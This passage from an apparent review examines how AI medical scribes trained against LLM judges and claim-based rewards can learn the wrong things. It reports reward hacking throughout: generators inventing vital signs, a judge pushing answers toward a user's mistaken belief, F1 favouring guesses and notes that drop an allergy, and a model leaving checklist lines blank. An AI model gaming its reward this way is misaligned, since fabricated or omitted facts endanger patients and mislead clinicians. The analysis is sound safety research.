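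$$\int_0^1 t(u)\,\frac{\beta e^{\beta u}}{e^{\beta}-1}\,du$$

The fraction is the weight that training gives to each score. At β = 10, the top tenth of scores gets 63% of the weight and the bottom half gets less than 1%. A judge could therefore grade the bottom half at random and do almost no harm, but errors near the top would have a large effect on the result. In their calculations, a reward that ranked only the best 10% of outputs correctly led to nearly optimal results at moderate distances from the base model.

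They also ran a training experiment on medical questions, and the results fit this account. They trained one model with rubrics written by comparing two good answers to each question, and another with rubrics written by comparing two excellent answers. The first model beat a fixed competitor 22.4% of the time, and the second 26.5%. GPT-4.1 both wrote the rubrics and picked the winners, so part of the gain could reflect its own preferences. However, the second model also scored higher on HealthBench, a medical benchmark with expert-curated rubrics, at 0.316 compared with 0.291.

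In other tasks, *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) found that systematic grading errors could slow learning, stop it early or make performance collapse, and that the overall error rate was a poor predictor of which would happen.

### A judge that rewards agreement

Dandapanthula and colleagues also tested the mechanism outside medicine, on sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. The language model Qwen3.8-27B answered trivia questions after the user had tentatively suggested a wrong answer, and it could choose only between that answer and the correct one. Its prompt included a short factual text supporting the correct answer and an instruction to answer independently of the user's belief. It chose the wrong answer 3.1% of the time.

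The same model was also the judge. Its rubric gave +1 for reinforcing what the user believed, 0 for a neutral answer or a polite correction, and −1 for hostility. With only two possible answers, the researchers could calculate the effect of optimisation exactly from the exponential formula, without any training. They did this for 58 questions whose answers they had confirmed, and repeated it with a smaller judge, Qwen3.5-9B.

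| β | Wrong answers, 27B judge | Wrong answers, 9B judge |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (no optimisation) | 3.1% | 3.1% |
| 1 | 6.4% | 6.9% |
| 2 | 12.6% | 14.5% |
| 4 | 37.7% | 45.0% |
| 8 | 89.5% | 92.0% |

These values of β are much smaller than those in the clinical example because the judge's error is much larger. If every wrong answer led by about 0.74 points, the formula would give 6%, 12%, 38% and 92%, close to the 27B judge's results. With correct grades, optimisation at β = 4 would have cut the error rate to 0.06%.

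The researchers calculated these results from the formula, so the results can't confirm that real training follows it. They do show that a real judge's preference can be strong enough to overwhelm a model that is right 97% of the time. But the researchers told the judge to prefer agreement, so the experiment doesn't show how often judges have such a preference by accident.

The harm also depended on what the user said. When the user wrongly rejected the correct answer instead of suggesting a wrong one, optimising against the same 27B judge slightly reduced the error rate, from 4.3% to 3.4%. A developer who tested only this case would have thought the judge was safe.

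### Where real training departs from the formula

The formula describes the result of perfect optimisation, which a developer can't compute for a real note generator. Khalaf and colleagues explain that choosing even the next word exactly as the formula requires would mean adding up the scores of every possible way to finish the text. Real training instead takes a limited number of small steps, based on a limited number of notes.

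The clinical experiment also departed from the formula by using DPO, which counted a lead of one point as much as a lead of ten. With fixed winners, DPO has no natural stopping point, because making the preferred note still more probable relative to the rejected one always improves the training objective a little. The number of updates therefore had much of the effect that β has in the formula, but there is no simple way to convert 32, 64 or 128 updates into the values of β in the worked example.

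A generator also uses the same parameters for every visit, whereas the formula treats each visit separately. *Wrong the Same Way* (Li, Pandey and Chen, 2026) studied the effect of this difference in a tiny model that learned 64 multiplication problems. For each problem, the grader accepted the correct answer and one particular wrong answer. Under the formula, the wrong answer's share of accepted answers should have stayed at about 13%, because both answers received the same reward.

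In practice, that share fell to 2.5% when every problem had its own wrong answer, and averaged 16% when all 64 problems had the same one. Training made a wrong answer less likely on problems where the grader rejected it and, because the problems shared parameters, also on the problem where the grader accepted it. When the grader accepted the same wrong answer everywhere, nothing made it less likely. The difference disappeared when each problem had its own parameters.

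The average of 16% is uncertain because results varied a lot between runs, and the median run ended slightly below the starting level. But with larger training steps, the share rose in all ten runs, by an average of 60 percentage points.

Invented vital signs look more like the wrong answer that works everywhere, because a generator can write 120/80 for any visit in which nobody states a blood pressure, and the completeness judge will usually reward it. Training might therefore spread this error faster than the formula predicts, while an invention that earns points in only one unusual visit might disappear.

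## How closely do LLM judges agree with clinicians about clinical text?

Before training an AI scribe against an LLM judge, a developer will normally check whether the judge grades notes the way clinicians do. Poor agreement is a reason not to start. A judge that agrees well with clinicians may still be unsafe to train against, because training changes which notes it has to grade. Agreement looks very good in some of the published results.

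### Two encouraging studies

Croxford, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Automating Evaluation of AI Text Generation in Healthcare*, tested LLM judges on AI-written summaries of patients' records from the University of Wisconsin's hospitals and clinics. Seven physicians had graded the summaries with the PDSQI-9, the instrument for summaries of many documents. The judges were given the same records and rubric. The best judge was OpenAI's o3-mini, which was also given five graded examples. It graded each summary in 22 seconds for five cents, while a physician would take ten minutes and cost $50, at an assumed $300 an hour.

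On 40 test summaries, o3-mini's scores had an intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC) of 0.818 with the physicians' scores (95% interval 0.772–0.854). An ICC is high when scores differ a lot from one summary to the next but little between graders of the same summary. The version Croxford and colleagues used measures consistency and is unaffected by any constant gap between graders, so the ICC would still be 1 if a judge scored every summary exactly one point higher than the physicians did.

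Two of the weaker judges, GPT-4o and Mixtral 8×22B, had almost the same ICC when working without examples, at 0.730 and 0.733. But Mixtral's scores were typically a point too high, which the ICC doesn't penalise. Krippendorff's alpha does penalise such gaps, and it was only 0.429 for Mixtral, compared with 0.574 for GPT-4o. The alpha for o3-mini was 0.677. It was lenient too, usually matching the physicians' scores or exceeding them by a point.

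The 0.818 is also the reliability of the average of two sets of scores, the physicians' and the judge's. The equivalent for a single set is about 0.69, which is closer to what most people would mean by the correlation between the judge and the physicians. Each set consisted of medians, one taken over seven physicians and the other over seven runs of the judge. The 22 seconds and five cents are for one run. A developer who calls the judge once per note during training will get noisier scores than those in the study.

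Croxford and colleagues also replaced each physician in turn with the judge and found no significant change in how well the group agreed. This result is reassuring, but the test was not demanding because the other six graders stayed the same.

*MedFactEval and MedAgentBrief* (Grolleau, Alsentzer and colleagues, 2026) tested the narrower question of whether LLMs can tell if key facts are present in AI-written discharge summaries, which describe a patient's hospital stay. For each of 30 Stanford patients, senior physicians listed three facts the summary had to include. A panel of ten LLMs voted on whether each fact was present, and the researchers compared the outcome with the majority vote of seven physicians.

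They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for the agreement that two graders would reach by chance:

$$\kappa=\frac{\text{observed agreement}-\text{chance agreement}}{1-\text{chance agreement}}$$

Correcting for chance agreement matters when one answer is much more common than the other. If physicians pass 90 notes out of 100 and a judge passes all 100, they agree on 90% of the notes. But the judge hasn't distinguished good notes from bad ones, and its kappa is 0.

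The panel's kappa was 0.81, while individual physicians, each compared with the majority of the other six, averaged 0.67. On summaries from a second system, the panel's kappa was 0.75 and its lead over an individual physician shrank to 0.02 (interval −0.11 to 0.15). Grolleau and colleagues conclude that the panel is no worse than a single physician, within a margin of 0.10. The interval for the second system extends slightly past that margin, so the case is a little weaker than they suggest, but the panel seems to have been about as good as one physician at this task.

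But the task was easier than grading a whole note, because a physician had already decided which facts mattered and the LLMs only had to look for them. If the doctor of the woman with the cough had listed only the new drug, the reason for the switch and the repeat blood tests, the panel would have passed a note that left out the ibuprofen.

Both results are fairly typical of the published evidence. In the review by Li and colleagues, the median kappa between judges and experts was 0.78 across 10 studies, and the median raw agreement was 0.83 across 13. The choice of reference can matter as much as the choice of statistic. In one study the review cites, a judge agreed with at least one expert 83% of the time, but with the majority of experts only 51%.

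### What changed when a judge replaced the experts

Hospitals and developers mostly want to know whether they would reach the same conclusions with an LLM judge as with experts. In *Cross-paradigm audit of large language model judges for clinical text evaluation*, Pakull, Warmer and colleagues (2026) tested this by having six LLMs judge four sets of German texts from University Hospital Essen that clinicians had already graded. All six models have freely downloadable weights, so a hospital can run them on its own computers. That is the realistic option for European hospitals, because privacy law makes it hard for them to send patient data to an outside company.

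The judges gave scores, made choices or assigned labels. For each of these three formats, the researchers picked a judge that matched the experts well and calculated what would have changed if that judge had replaced the experts.

| Format | Texts | Effect of replacing the experts (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Score from 1 to 5 | 105 summaries of radiology, pathology and surgery reports; 97 summaries of nursing records | 57.2% of ratings changed (48.5–64.8%) |
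| Choice between two texts | 35 pairs of discharge summaries, one written by a person and one by an LLM | 41.7% of winners changed (26.9–58.4%) |
| Error label | 710 sections of letters explaining cancer test results and recommendations to patients | 10% of major or critical errors missed (5–18%) |

The researchers chose these judges using the same texts, so the figures probably overstate how well they perform. The 10% comes from the best combination of model and instructions, and the worst missed 87% of the major or critical errors.

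However, the 57.2% includes every difference, even a 4 that became a 5, and experts also differ from each other. By the researchers' benchmark for a human grader, an expert's rating was typically 0.53 points from the consensus on the report summaries and 0.82 points from it on the nursing summaries. Most judges did about as well as the benchmark on the nursing summaries, but all of them did worse on the report summaries.

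### The judge's errors leaned in particular directions

On any one criterion, most disagreements between the experts and the judge that replaced them, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, were in the same direction. If the judge's errors were random, it would have overrated a criterion about as often as it underrated it. Its largest error was on succinctness, where it rated the report summaries 1.31 points higher than the experts did on a five-point scale. The table gives its average error on five other criteria.

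| Criterion | Report summaries | Nursing summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate | +0.66 | +0.56 |
| Comprehensible | +0.88 | +0.32 |
| Organized | +0.29 | +0.53 |
| Useful | +0.54 | −0.21 |
| Thorough | −0.48 | −1.05 |

The LLM judge rated the texts higher than the clinicians did for accuracy, clarity and conciseness, but lower for thoroughness. Pakull and colleagues call this an inversion of clinical priorities and note that it resembles a bias towards long answers that other researchers have found in LLM judges outside medicine.

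How much harm this would do in training depends on which texts the judge overrates. The scale stops at 5, so the judge can't overrate the accuracy of texts that the experts gave full marks, and the extra points must go to texts that the experts marked down. This narrows the gap in scores between accurate and inaccurate texts, whereas an equal error of 0.66 points on every text would cancel out. A generator trained against such a judge would be rewarded less for accuracy than it should be.

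The error on usefulness changed sign between the two sets of texts, so a developer can't measure a judge's bias on one kind of document and subtract it from the scores on another.

### Order of presentation and AI-written text

In the pairs of discharge summaries, the clinicians preferred the human-written one 84.6% of the time and the AI-written one 7.4% of the time, and called the rest ties. The judge chose the AI-written summary 33.7% of the time, more than four times as often as the clinicians did, and never called a tie. A hospital that used this judge to decide whether AI could write its discharge summaries would have overestimated how often clinicians preferred the AI's work.

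The judges' choices also depended on which summary came first. Pakull and colleagues showed each pair in both orders, and the judges changed their verdict in 17% to 34% of cases. Google's MedGemma, a model with extra medical training, agreed with the experts 54% of the time when the human-written summary came first and 30% when it came second. Agreement for gpt-oss-120b changed little with the order (50% and 48%).

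Pakull and colleagues conclude that every judge preferred AI-written text, partly because judges that changed their verdict when the summaries were reordered usually switched to the AI-written one. This inference is doubtful. A judge that picks a different summary after the order changes has picked the same position twice, so these reversals are mainly evidence of position bias. Random errors could also explain some of the AI-written summaries' larger share, because a judge choosing at random would pick them half the time. MedGemma's results are harder to explain that way. It agreed with the experts 42% of the time, averaged over both orders, which is slightly below the 50% expected by chance. This suggests a real preference for the AI-written text, although 35 pairs are too few to provide strong evidence.

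Better evidence comes from outside medicine. Genovese and colleagues describe a judge built on GPT-4 that scored GPT-3.5 summaries higher than human-written ones, even when human graders preferred the human-written ones. Its developers warned that training a model on such scores could create a self-reinforcing loop.

In training, both notes in a comparison usually come from the same generator, so a general preference for AI-written text can't give either one an advantage. The judge could still favour the draft with more of the features behind that preference. Position bias is easier to deal with, because a developer can show the judge each pair in both orders and discard the pairs on which it changes its verdict, though this takes twice as many judge calls.

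### Disagreement where the experts were unanimous

Pakull and colleagues sorted the texts by how closely the experts agreed. In the scoring format, the judges' ratings diverged most from the experts' on texts that every expert had rated the same. This is worrying because those texts have the clearest right answers. Pakull and colleagues add that clinicians will also defer to the judge most readily on these texts.

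The finding is easy to overread, though, because the measure is stricter where experts agree, as Pakull and colleagues point out. It compares the whole spread of the experts' ratings with the spread of the judge's. If four experts give a text 3, 4, 4 and 5 and the judge gives it a 5, the ratings partly overlap. If all four experts give it a 4, the same 5 overlaps with none of their ratings and counts as a much larger divergence. The judges' average distance from the experts' median rating actually fell slightly as the experts agreed more.

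The judges do not seem to have been much more reliable on the easy cases, although a good grader should be. A developer would be wrong to assume that a judge errs only on borderline notes.

### How high agreement and frequent errors can both be true

Pakull and colleagues could have reported much higher agreement as their main result from the same data, because they also measured it with Gwet's coefficient, which corrects for chance differently from kappa. By that measure, the judges' agreement was between 0.62 and 0.87 on the report summaries and between 0.69 and 0.86 on the nursing summaries. The researchers' scale counts anything above 0.6 as substantial agreement and anything above 0.8 as almost perfect. Agreement looked poor only on the choice between two discharge summaries, where it was 0.20 to 0.50.

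For ratings from 1 to 5, Gwet's coefficient gives partial credit for near misses. The penalty grows with the square of the difference between the two ratings, so a one-point error gets a sixteenth of the penalty for a four-point error. If the experts rate every note 4 and the judge rates every note 5, the coefficient is 0.88, even though they never give the same rating.

Gwet's coefficient can overrate a judge when the labels are pass or fail. It was designed to stay high when nearly all the texts fall into one category, where kappa can be misleadingly low. The judge in the earlier example, which passes all 100 notes when physicians pass 90, has a kappa of 0 but a Gwet's coefficient of 0.89, which would count as almost perfect agreement even though the judge never found an error.

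Similarly, a developer who chose a judge for the patient letters by Gwet's coefficient would have ranked last the one that found 90% of the major and critical errors. Its coefficient was low (0.52) because it also raised many false alarms.

Averaging over criteria also hides errors, because a judge that overrates succinctness and underrates thoroughness can have an average error close to zero. High agreement mostly means that the judge is rarely far off. The judge may still make small errors that always go in the same direction, which training can amplify.

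### Do detailed rules or panels of judges help?

Pakull and colleagues tried to help LLM judges understand the criteria by giving them the detailed rules that the human graders had studied before they started. In the scoring format, the rules instead increased every model's average error. The researchers suggest that the rules replaced the meaning a model had already learned for a word such as "thorough" with an unfamiliar definition.

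In the labelling format, the rules helped four models find more errors but made MedGemma find fewer. Graded examples worked better than rules for scores and choices. For labels, the examples raised one model's detection rate by 17 percentage points and lowered another's by 15. No set of instructions improved any model's results in all three formats.

Croxford and colleagues conclude nearly the opposite from their own work, that a judge needs a precise definition of every item and every grade. The two findings may be compatible, because the instructions that Pakull and colleagues started with already contained the rubric the human graders saw. Their experiment therefore shows only that adding a longer set of rules can backfire. Either way, a developer can't assume that a more detailed rubric is better without testing it against expert grades.

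Another remedy is to take a majority vote among several judges. How much this helps depends on how much their errors overlap. If three judges each misgrade 10% of notes and their errors are independent, the majority misgrades only 2.8%, but if they all misgrade the same notes, the majority still misgrades 10%.

Results are mixed on whether panels of LLM judges agree with clinicians better than single judges do. Grolleau and colleagues' panel of ten agreed with the physicians substantially better than any of its members did alone. Pakull and colleagues found no measurable gain from a majority vote of three models. In the Wisconsin study, a panel whose members discussed their scores had an ICC of 0.768, lower than the 0.818 of o3-mini alone, although the panel's errors were more evenly balanced between too high and too low.

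Discussion between LLM judges can move their scores away from physicians' ratings, as in an example from Croxford and colleagues. The physicians' median rating for the organisation of one summary was 3, and o3-mini on its own also gave it a 3. When several copies of o3-mini discussed the same summary, one copy told to grade generously and another told to grade strictly both gave it a 5. A third copy, which decided the final score, accepted the 5 because the other two agreed.

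The panel of ten may have done better because its members voted separately and answered a simple question: whether a particular fact appears in a text. A model might occasionally get this wrong, but different models will make mistakes in different places. Judging whether a text is succinct depends more on tendencies that the models share.

### Errors that judges share with each other and with the generator

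The same overlap can exist between a judge and the model that wrote the note. Li and colleagues warn in their review that models from the same family tend to have similar training data and similar gaps in knowledge. If a GPT model writes a false statement because of such a gap, a GPT judge may accept it for the same reason, in which case the score isn't the independent check it appears to be.

This argument is plausible, but the size of the effect is unclear. Croxford and colleagues looked for it by having GPT-4o and Mixtral judge summaries from three models, including GPT-4o. The two judges did not differ significantly in how well they agreed with the physicians. GPT-4o was stricter with its own summaries than Mixtral was, but this is weak evidence because Mixtral was lenient in general. In Essen, Qwen3-235B was one of the judges of AI discharge summaries it had written, and it did not stand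 out as the most favourable to them. If models from different companies share the same tendencies, choosing a judge from another family will help less than Li and colleagues' argument suggests.

They also describe errors that don't depend on model family. Judges reward fluent writing even when it contains factual mistakes, and they treat clear organisation as completeness. They cite a study of clinical summaries in which an automatic measure of textual similarity tracked expert opinion more closely than some judges' scores did.

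Ghafouri (2026), in *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?*, directly measured how much LLM judges overlap in the errors they miss. The judges evaluated actions that AI agents took in a simulated health record, such as ordering a drug, rather than clinical notes. Ghafouri planted one error in each of 416 copies of correct action sequences, then scored judges by how much more often they flagged the faulty copies than the correct originals. The best single judge scored 0.81, and six judges together scored only about 0.85 because they mostly missed the same errors.

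Some of the details may also apply to notes. When the judges could see everything the agent had done and retrieved, the hardest error for them to detect was a clinical value that contradicted the record, which resembles a fabrication in a note. Ghafouri read 40 of the explanations that judges gave for passing a sequence. In nine of them, the judge acknowledged the contradiction but passed the sequence anyway.

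Medical training did not help the LLM judges in either study. MedGemma, the medically trained model, was the only one of Ghafouri's judges to miss any tenfold overdoses, and it missed four of nine. It also detected the smallest share of errors in the Essen patient letters.

### What happens when the texts change

These results all come from summaries, letters and actions in a health record, not from notes written by an AI scribe. A short note based on a single transcript may be easier to grade than a summary of a long record. Most of the weaker results also come from models that a hospital can run itself, and the strongest commercial models of late 2026 might agree with clinicians more closely.

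Even closer agreement with clinicians in these studies would not show whether a judge stays accurate when a generator is trained to raise its score. In all of them, the judge graded a fixed set of texts, and no generator had been trained that way. The Wisconsin summaries, for example, came from three language models that had never received feedback from o3-mini.

Agreement between an LLM judge and human graders can fall sharply when the material changes. In one result from Li and colleagues' review, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 checked medical concepts and agreed well with human graders, with a kappa of 0.78, but its kappa dropped to 0.24 after the researchers altered the concepts. Training a generator selects for changes that earn a higher score from the judge, which these alterations were not designed to do.

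## Does grading a note claim by claim prevent omissions and fabrications?

The completeness judge rewarded invented vital signs because its rubric deducted no points for false statements. The whole-note judges that Fox and colleagues tested rarely detected missing facts. A developer can try to fix both problems by splitting the note into single statements, or claims, and checking each one against the conversation. Fabrications and omissions then lower the score, but the usual way of adding up the claims deducts no more for a missing drug allergy than for a missing trivial detail.

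### How a claim-level reward works

A claim is a statement that can be true or false by itself, so "Stop lisinopril, start losartan" contains two. The faithful note about the woman with the cough contains about nine.

Jhaveri, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Long-Form Clinical Text Generation with Claim-Based Rewards*, turned this kind of grading into a training reward at Oracle Health, using a method called DocLens that other researchers had published in 2024. GPT-4o first reads the conversation and lists the claims it contains, which become the reference list. It then extracts the claims from each draft note. Claim precision is the share of the draft's claims that the conversation supports, and claim recall is the share of the reference claims that the draft contains. The reward combines the two in an F1 score:

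$$F_1=\frac{2\times\text{precision}\times\text{recall}}{\text{precision}+\text{recall}}$$

F1 stays fairly close to the lower of precision and recall. A note that said only "Dry cough for three weeks" would have perfect precision but a recall of 1/9, so its F1 would be only 0.2.

Suppose the scribe adds "Blood pressure 132/84" to the faithful note, though nobody stated a reading. The completeness judge would have given the note an extra point or two. With claim-by-claim grading, precision falls to 9/10 and F1 falls from 1 to 0.95, as long as GPT-4o detects that the reading was invented. Leaving out the ibuprofen instead lowers recall to 8/9 and F1 to 0.94.

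### What happened when Oracle Health trained on it

Jhaveri and colleagues used GRPO to train Llama-3.1-8B, a small language model, which wrote three drafts for each visit. They trained it on 800 conversations and tested it on 200 held-out conversations and on ACI-Bench. In a second version, any draft with an F1 below 0.6 got a reward of zero.

| Test set | Generator | Claim precision | Claim recall | F1 |
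|---|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out conversations | Base model | 0.8436 | 0.6460 | 0.7317 |
| | Trained, 3 passes | 0.8987 | 0.6919 | 0.7819 |
| | Trained with cut-off, 2 passes | 0.8992 | 0.6887 | 0.7800 |
| ACI-Bench | Base model | 0.8861 | 0.6521 | 0.7528 |
| | Trained, 3 passes | 0.9081 | 0.6965 | 0.7876 |
| | Trained with cut-off, 2 passes | 0.8957 | 0.6959 | 0.7824 |

Both precision and recall improved, even on ACI-Bench, which the generator had not trained on. The cut-off made little difference to the final scores. Jhaveri and colleagues say it saved a pass through the data, but they report results for the version without it only after three passes, so that version may not have needed the third pass either.

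The same GPT-4o grading supplied both the reward and the scores in the table, so the scores would also have risen if the generator had learned to exploit GPT-4o's mistakes. The outside check came from GPT-5, and no clinician graded the notes. GPT-5 preferred the trained generator's notes for completeness and brevity and counted fewer hallucinations in them. The abstract reports that GPT-5 also preferred them for factuality, but the results section describes the two sets as "almost preferred equally" on that point. GPT-5's instructions labelled the trained generator's note "GRPO" and the other "Base", so the comparison was not blind.

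This is still mildly good news. Training against the completeness judge made invented vital signs far more common, and nothing similar shows up here.

Recall stayed near 0.69, so the trained generator's notes still left out about three in ten reference claims. Some of those omissions may be appropriate, because a list of everything said in a visit includes facts that a good note would skip. Fox and colleagues built a deliberately simple checker of this kind, which listed about 62 facts per visit and found something missing in 98.7% of notes that they had carefully repaired to be complete. We therefore can't tell from a recall of 0.69 whether the notes left out small talk or important facts such as allergies.

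Kalavantavanich, Ponarchar and colleagues (*ASCRIBE*, 2026) tried a similar reward on Thai notes, with more mixed results. On 50 test visits, their generator's recall rose from 38.4% to 61.4%, while its precision fell from 84.7% to 83.5%. Precision is the share of a note's statements that are supported, so it can hold steady while the number of unsupported statements grows. If the notes went from 20 statements to 30, those percentages would mean about five unsupported statements per note instead of three.

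### How the reward can prefer the more dangerous note

A visit might have 20 reference claims, one of which is that the patient is allergic to penicillin. Note A contains 14 of them, including the allergy, plus one unsupported claim, the stock phrase "All questions were answered." Note B leaves out both the allergy and the stock phrase but includes the fact that the patient drove to the clinic.

| | Correct claims | Unsupported claims | Precision | Recall | F1 |
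|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Note A (has the allergy) | 14 | 1 | 14/15 | 14/20 | 0.80 |
| Note B (lacks the allergy) | 14 | 0 | 14/14 | 14/20 | 0.82 |

Note B scores higher, although a doctor relying on it could prescribe penicillin to someone who is allergic to it. It scores higher only because it leaves out the stock phrase. Replacing the allergy with the drive to the clinic didn't lower its score, because each counts as one claim out of 20. If these were two drafts in the same GRPO group, training would make Note B more probable relative to Note A. The 0.6 cut-off wouldn't prevent this, because both notes score well above it.

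GPT-4o makes no grading errors in this example. The problem is worse if it leaves the allergy off the reference list, because a draft then loses no points for omitting the allergy. Omitting it may even raise the score. Jhaveri and colleagues define precision by checking the draft's claims against the conversation, but elsewhere they describe comparing them with the reference list. If the code uses the reference list, a draft that correctly records the allergy loses points for an unsupported claim.

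Extractors miss some facts. Kalavantavanich and colleagues had a physician check the facts that Gemini 2.5 Pro extracted from 23 visits. It missed 3.5% of the 571 facts on the physician's list, or nearly one per visit, and lost important details from another 4.2%. Fox and colleagues got a better result with their own extractor, which recovered 646 of 650 facts that people had written down for invented consultations, but they counted only the extractions that had passed a panel of model critics.

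A model may learn to leave out facts when omitting them doesn't lower its reward. In *Unmentioned Checklist Findings Change How Reinforcement Learning Appears to Improve Chest Radiograph Report Checking*, Vosoughi, Kasturi and colleagues (2026) trained a model to fill in a checklist of 12 chest X-ray findings. During training, their software recorded every unmentioned finding as absent, so leaving a line blank earned the same reward as writing "absent". The model listed 10.4 findings on average before training, and 7.6, 10.7 and 11.9 after three separate training runs. The checklists lost more than a quarter of their entries in one run but grew longer in the other two.

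F1 also has a weakness on the fabrication side, because it encourages guessing. Suppose the recording is unclear and the generator isn't sure whether the patient takes a certain drug. If every correct claim in the note matches one reference claim, F1 simplifies to

$$F_1=\frac{2\times\text{correct claims}}{\text{claims in the note}+\text{reference claims}}$$

Adding a claim raises the denominator of F1 by one, and raises the numerator by two if the claim is correct. A guess therefore raises the score on average whenever its chance of being right is more than half the current F1. For Note A, with an F1 of 0.80, that threshold is 40%. A correct guess would raise its score to 0.83 and a wrong one would lower it to 0.78. Training on F1 can therefore reward a generator for listing a drug that the patient probably doesn't take, which no clinician would want.

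### Making important facts count for more

An obvious fix is to give important claims more weight. If the allergy counts as five claims, recall becomes 18/24 for Note A and 14/24 for Note B. Their F1 scores are then 0.83 and 0.74, so Note A, the safer note, scores higher. Counting the allergy as two claims would also put Note A ahead, but only just.

Kalavantavanich and colleagues worked with physicians to define six levels of clinical significance, ranging from facts that affect the diagnosis to irrelevant ones, with drug allergies in the third level. Their generator, Gemma-4-E4B, lists the facts in the conversation, labels each with a level and then writes the note. Training rewards it for finding the right facts and labelling them correctly, and for the note's format, completeness and precision.

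They compared this with a reward like the one Jhaveri and colleagues used, using the same instructions and real training visits. Recall of facts in the top three levels barely rose, from 71.0% to 71.2% on one test set and from 71.8% to 72.1% on the other. Precision rose more, by 2.3 and 1.1 points.

We can learn little from this result about whether weighting works, because the completeness reward still counted every fact equally. The generator earned credit for labelling an allergy as important, but no more credit for including it in the note than for including any other fact. Training on synthetic conversations helped much more, raising recall of the important facts to 75.7% and 77.9%. The scores have the same limitation as the Oracle results, because they came from the same kind of LLM grading as the rewards and only one physician had checked that grading.

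At least one recent project does not try to weight claims. *Robust Summarization of Doctor-Patient Conversations* (2026) describes a note generator trained to raise its F1 score for medical concepts, the official metric of the competition it entered.

Fox and colleagues have the best evidence on using importance to detect omissions, although they didn't train a generator. Their checker lists the facts in the transcript without seeing the note, then checks whether the note contains each one. On pairs of notes that differed by one missing fact, it ranked the flawed note lower 79% of the time. The same judge model did so 57% of the time when it gave each note a single score. Giving it the list of facts but still asking for one overall score raised this only to 63%, so most of the gain came from requiring a separate verdict on each fact.

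Averaging these verdicts discarded much of the information. Each visit had about 38 facts, so an omission lowered a note's coverage only slightly. Complete notes averaged 95.3% coverage, and notes with an omission averaged 92.9%. When the researchers instead flagged any note that lacked a fact graded critical, they caught 20.6% of the notes with omissions. A threshold on average coverage with the same false-alarm rate, 2.1%, caught 7.6%.

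The dilution matters somewhat less in GRPO, where the drafts come from the same visit and even a small difference in score affects training. But a draft that omits the allergy can still get the higher score by including one more trivial fact. A reward that dropped to zero whenever a critical fact was missing would prevent this, if the checker could recognise the omission.

Grading a note claim by claim often fails to prevent omissions. On the full set of test notes, the rule for critical facts caught 24.6% of omissions and falsely flagged 2.7% of complete notes. A penalty that applies a quarter of the time still discourages omissions during training, so the danger lies in those the checker misses every time. The rule caught none of the 57 cases in which a fact was missing from its proper place but restated elsewhere in the note. A generator trained against this rule could learn to mention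 a drug allergy only in passing under the plan, where a doctor checking the allergy list would not see it.

Someone also has to decide which facts are critical. Two frontier models grading the same facts without written criteria barely agreed (a kappa of 0.18), while two models using a detailed rubric reached 0.66. A physician on the research team regraded ten facts that had triggered the rule and called only one critical at first, then six after looking at the context again. Broadening the rule to include less serious facts raised detection to 59.0% but also flagged 35.7% of complete notes.

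The checker's other weakness is that it misses fabrications, because adding a false statement to a note doesn't remove any of the listed facts. Its coverage score ranked notes with added or altered facts below their clean versions only 66% of the time, compared with 94% for the best whole-note design. A developer who uses it needs a separate check for fabrications.

### When is an inference a fabrication?

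To check a note for fabrications, a judge needs a rule for what counts as supported by the conversation. Doctors expect a note to translate what patients say into medical terms and to draw some conclusions from it. Vachhani, Shrisvastava and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Literal Summarization*, tested how much this rule matters using notes from 100 visits at the company Augnito. A strict judge, which accepted only what somebody had explicitly said, found a hallucination rate of 35.2%, while human annotators found 10.4%. A second judge, which also accepted paraphrases and reasonable medical inferences and could look up terms in a medical database, found 9.1%.

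Some of the strict judge's objections were wrong. In Vachhani and colleagues' example, a patient takes Zestril, and the judge rejected "lisinopril" although it is the same drug. It also rejected "nausea without emesis" because the patient had said "vomiting". A generator trained against this judge would learn to copy the patient's words. Vachhani and colleagues warn that such penalties could suppress reasoning that a note needs.

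Their lenient judge makes the opposite mistake and accepts claims that the transcript doesn't support. It accepted "Alert, in no acute distress" as a standard summary for a patient with normal vital signs, but nobody in the transcript mentions his vital signs that day. It also accepted a plan to consider referring him to a gastroenterologist, because guidelines recommend this if symptoms persist. The doctor never suggested a referral, but the next clinician to read the note would think the doctor had.

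In training, this leniency would reward padding. If 18 of a note's 20 claims are supported, adding two stock phrases that the judge accepts raises precision from 90% to 91%. The gain is small, but the phrases are easy to add to every note.

The close match between 9.1% and 10.4% is also weaker evidence than it looks, because it compares only overall rates, and two graders can flag the same share of claims while flagging different ones. Vachhani and colleagues say both judges still catch real fabrications, but their two examples, a family history of colorectal cancer and an allergy to sulfonamides, don't appear in the note they print.

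That note does contain a smoking history of "15 pack-years", the equivalent of a pack a day for fifteen years. The patient said only that he had smoked for about fifteen years. If he smoked two packs a day, the true figure is 30, which is above the threshold of 20 that US guidelines use when recommending lung cancer screening. The claim-by-claim comparison of the two judges doesn't include the pack-year figure.

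Kalavantavanich and colleagues took a middle position. Their precision judge accepts paraphrases and medical terms but rejects anything inferred. That would catch the referral and the pack-years, but it could also penalise a sensible working diagnosis that the doctor never named. A better rule might depend on the kind of statement. A note can reasonably include a diagnosis inferred from symptoms if it is marked as tentative, but an examination finding, a number or a treatment plan should need a source. No experiment here tested such a rule as a training reward.

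### Reward models that grade each step

The reward model that Wang and colleagues trained on notes with planted errors is process-supervised and follows no written rules. Process-supervised means that it learned from a label on each step of a note, so it can identify which sentence is wrong. It covers only the assessment and plan, where each of the patient's problems is a step, and so is every sentence about that problem. Further steps are for judging whether the note covers each problem fully and whether it omits any problems, and the last is for grading the note overall.

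To get training data without asking physicians to label every sentence, the researchers started with notes they treated as correct. They used Gemini Pro 1.5 to write false, invented and unhelpfully vague sentences, which they swapped into the notes. They also deleted sentences and whole problems to create omissions. They labeled steps with errors as minus and the others as plus, then trained a version of Llama-3.1-8B to predict these labels.

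In one of their examples, a patient has neck pain after a car accident, and the faulty note leaves out the MRI the doctor ordered. The reward model gives the completeness step for that problem a score of 0.11. Because the model multiplies the step scores, this one omission cuts the note's total score by a factor of about nine. With F1, missing one claim out of 20 lowers an otherwise perfect score by less than 0.03.

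Multiplying the scores prevents many small successes from hiding a serious failure, but a trivial failure lowers the overall score just as much if the model assigns both failures the same probability. The model also wouldn't detect a penicillin allergy left out of the patient's history, because it doesn't grade that part of the note.

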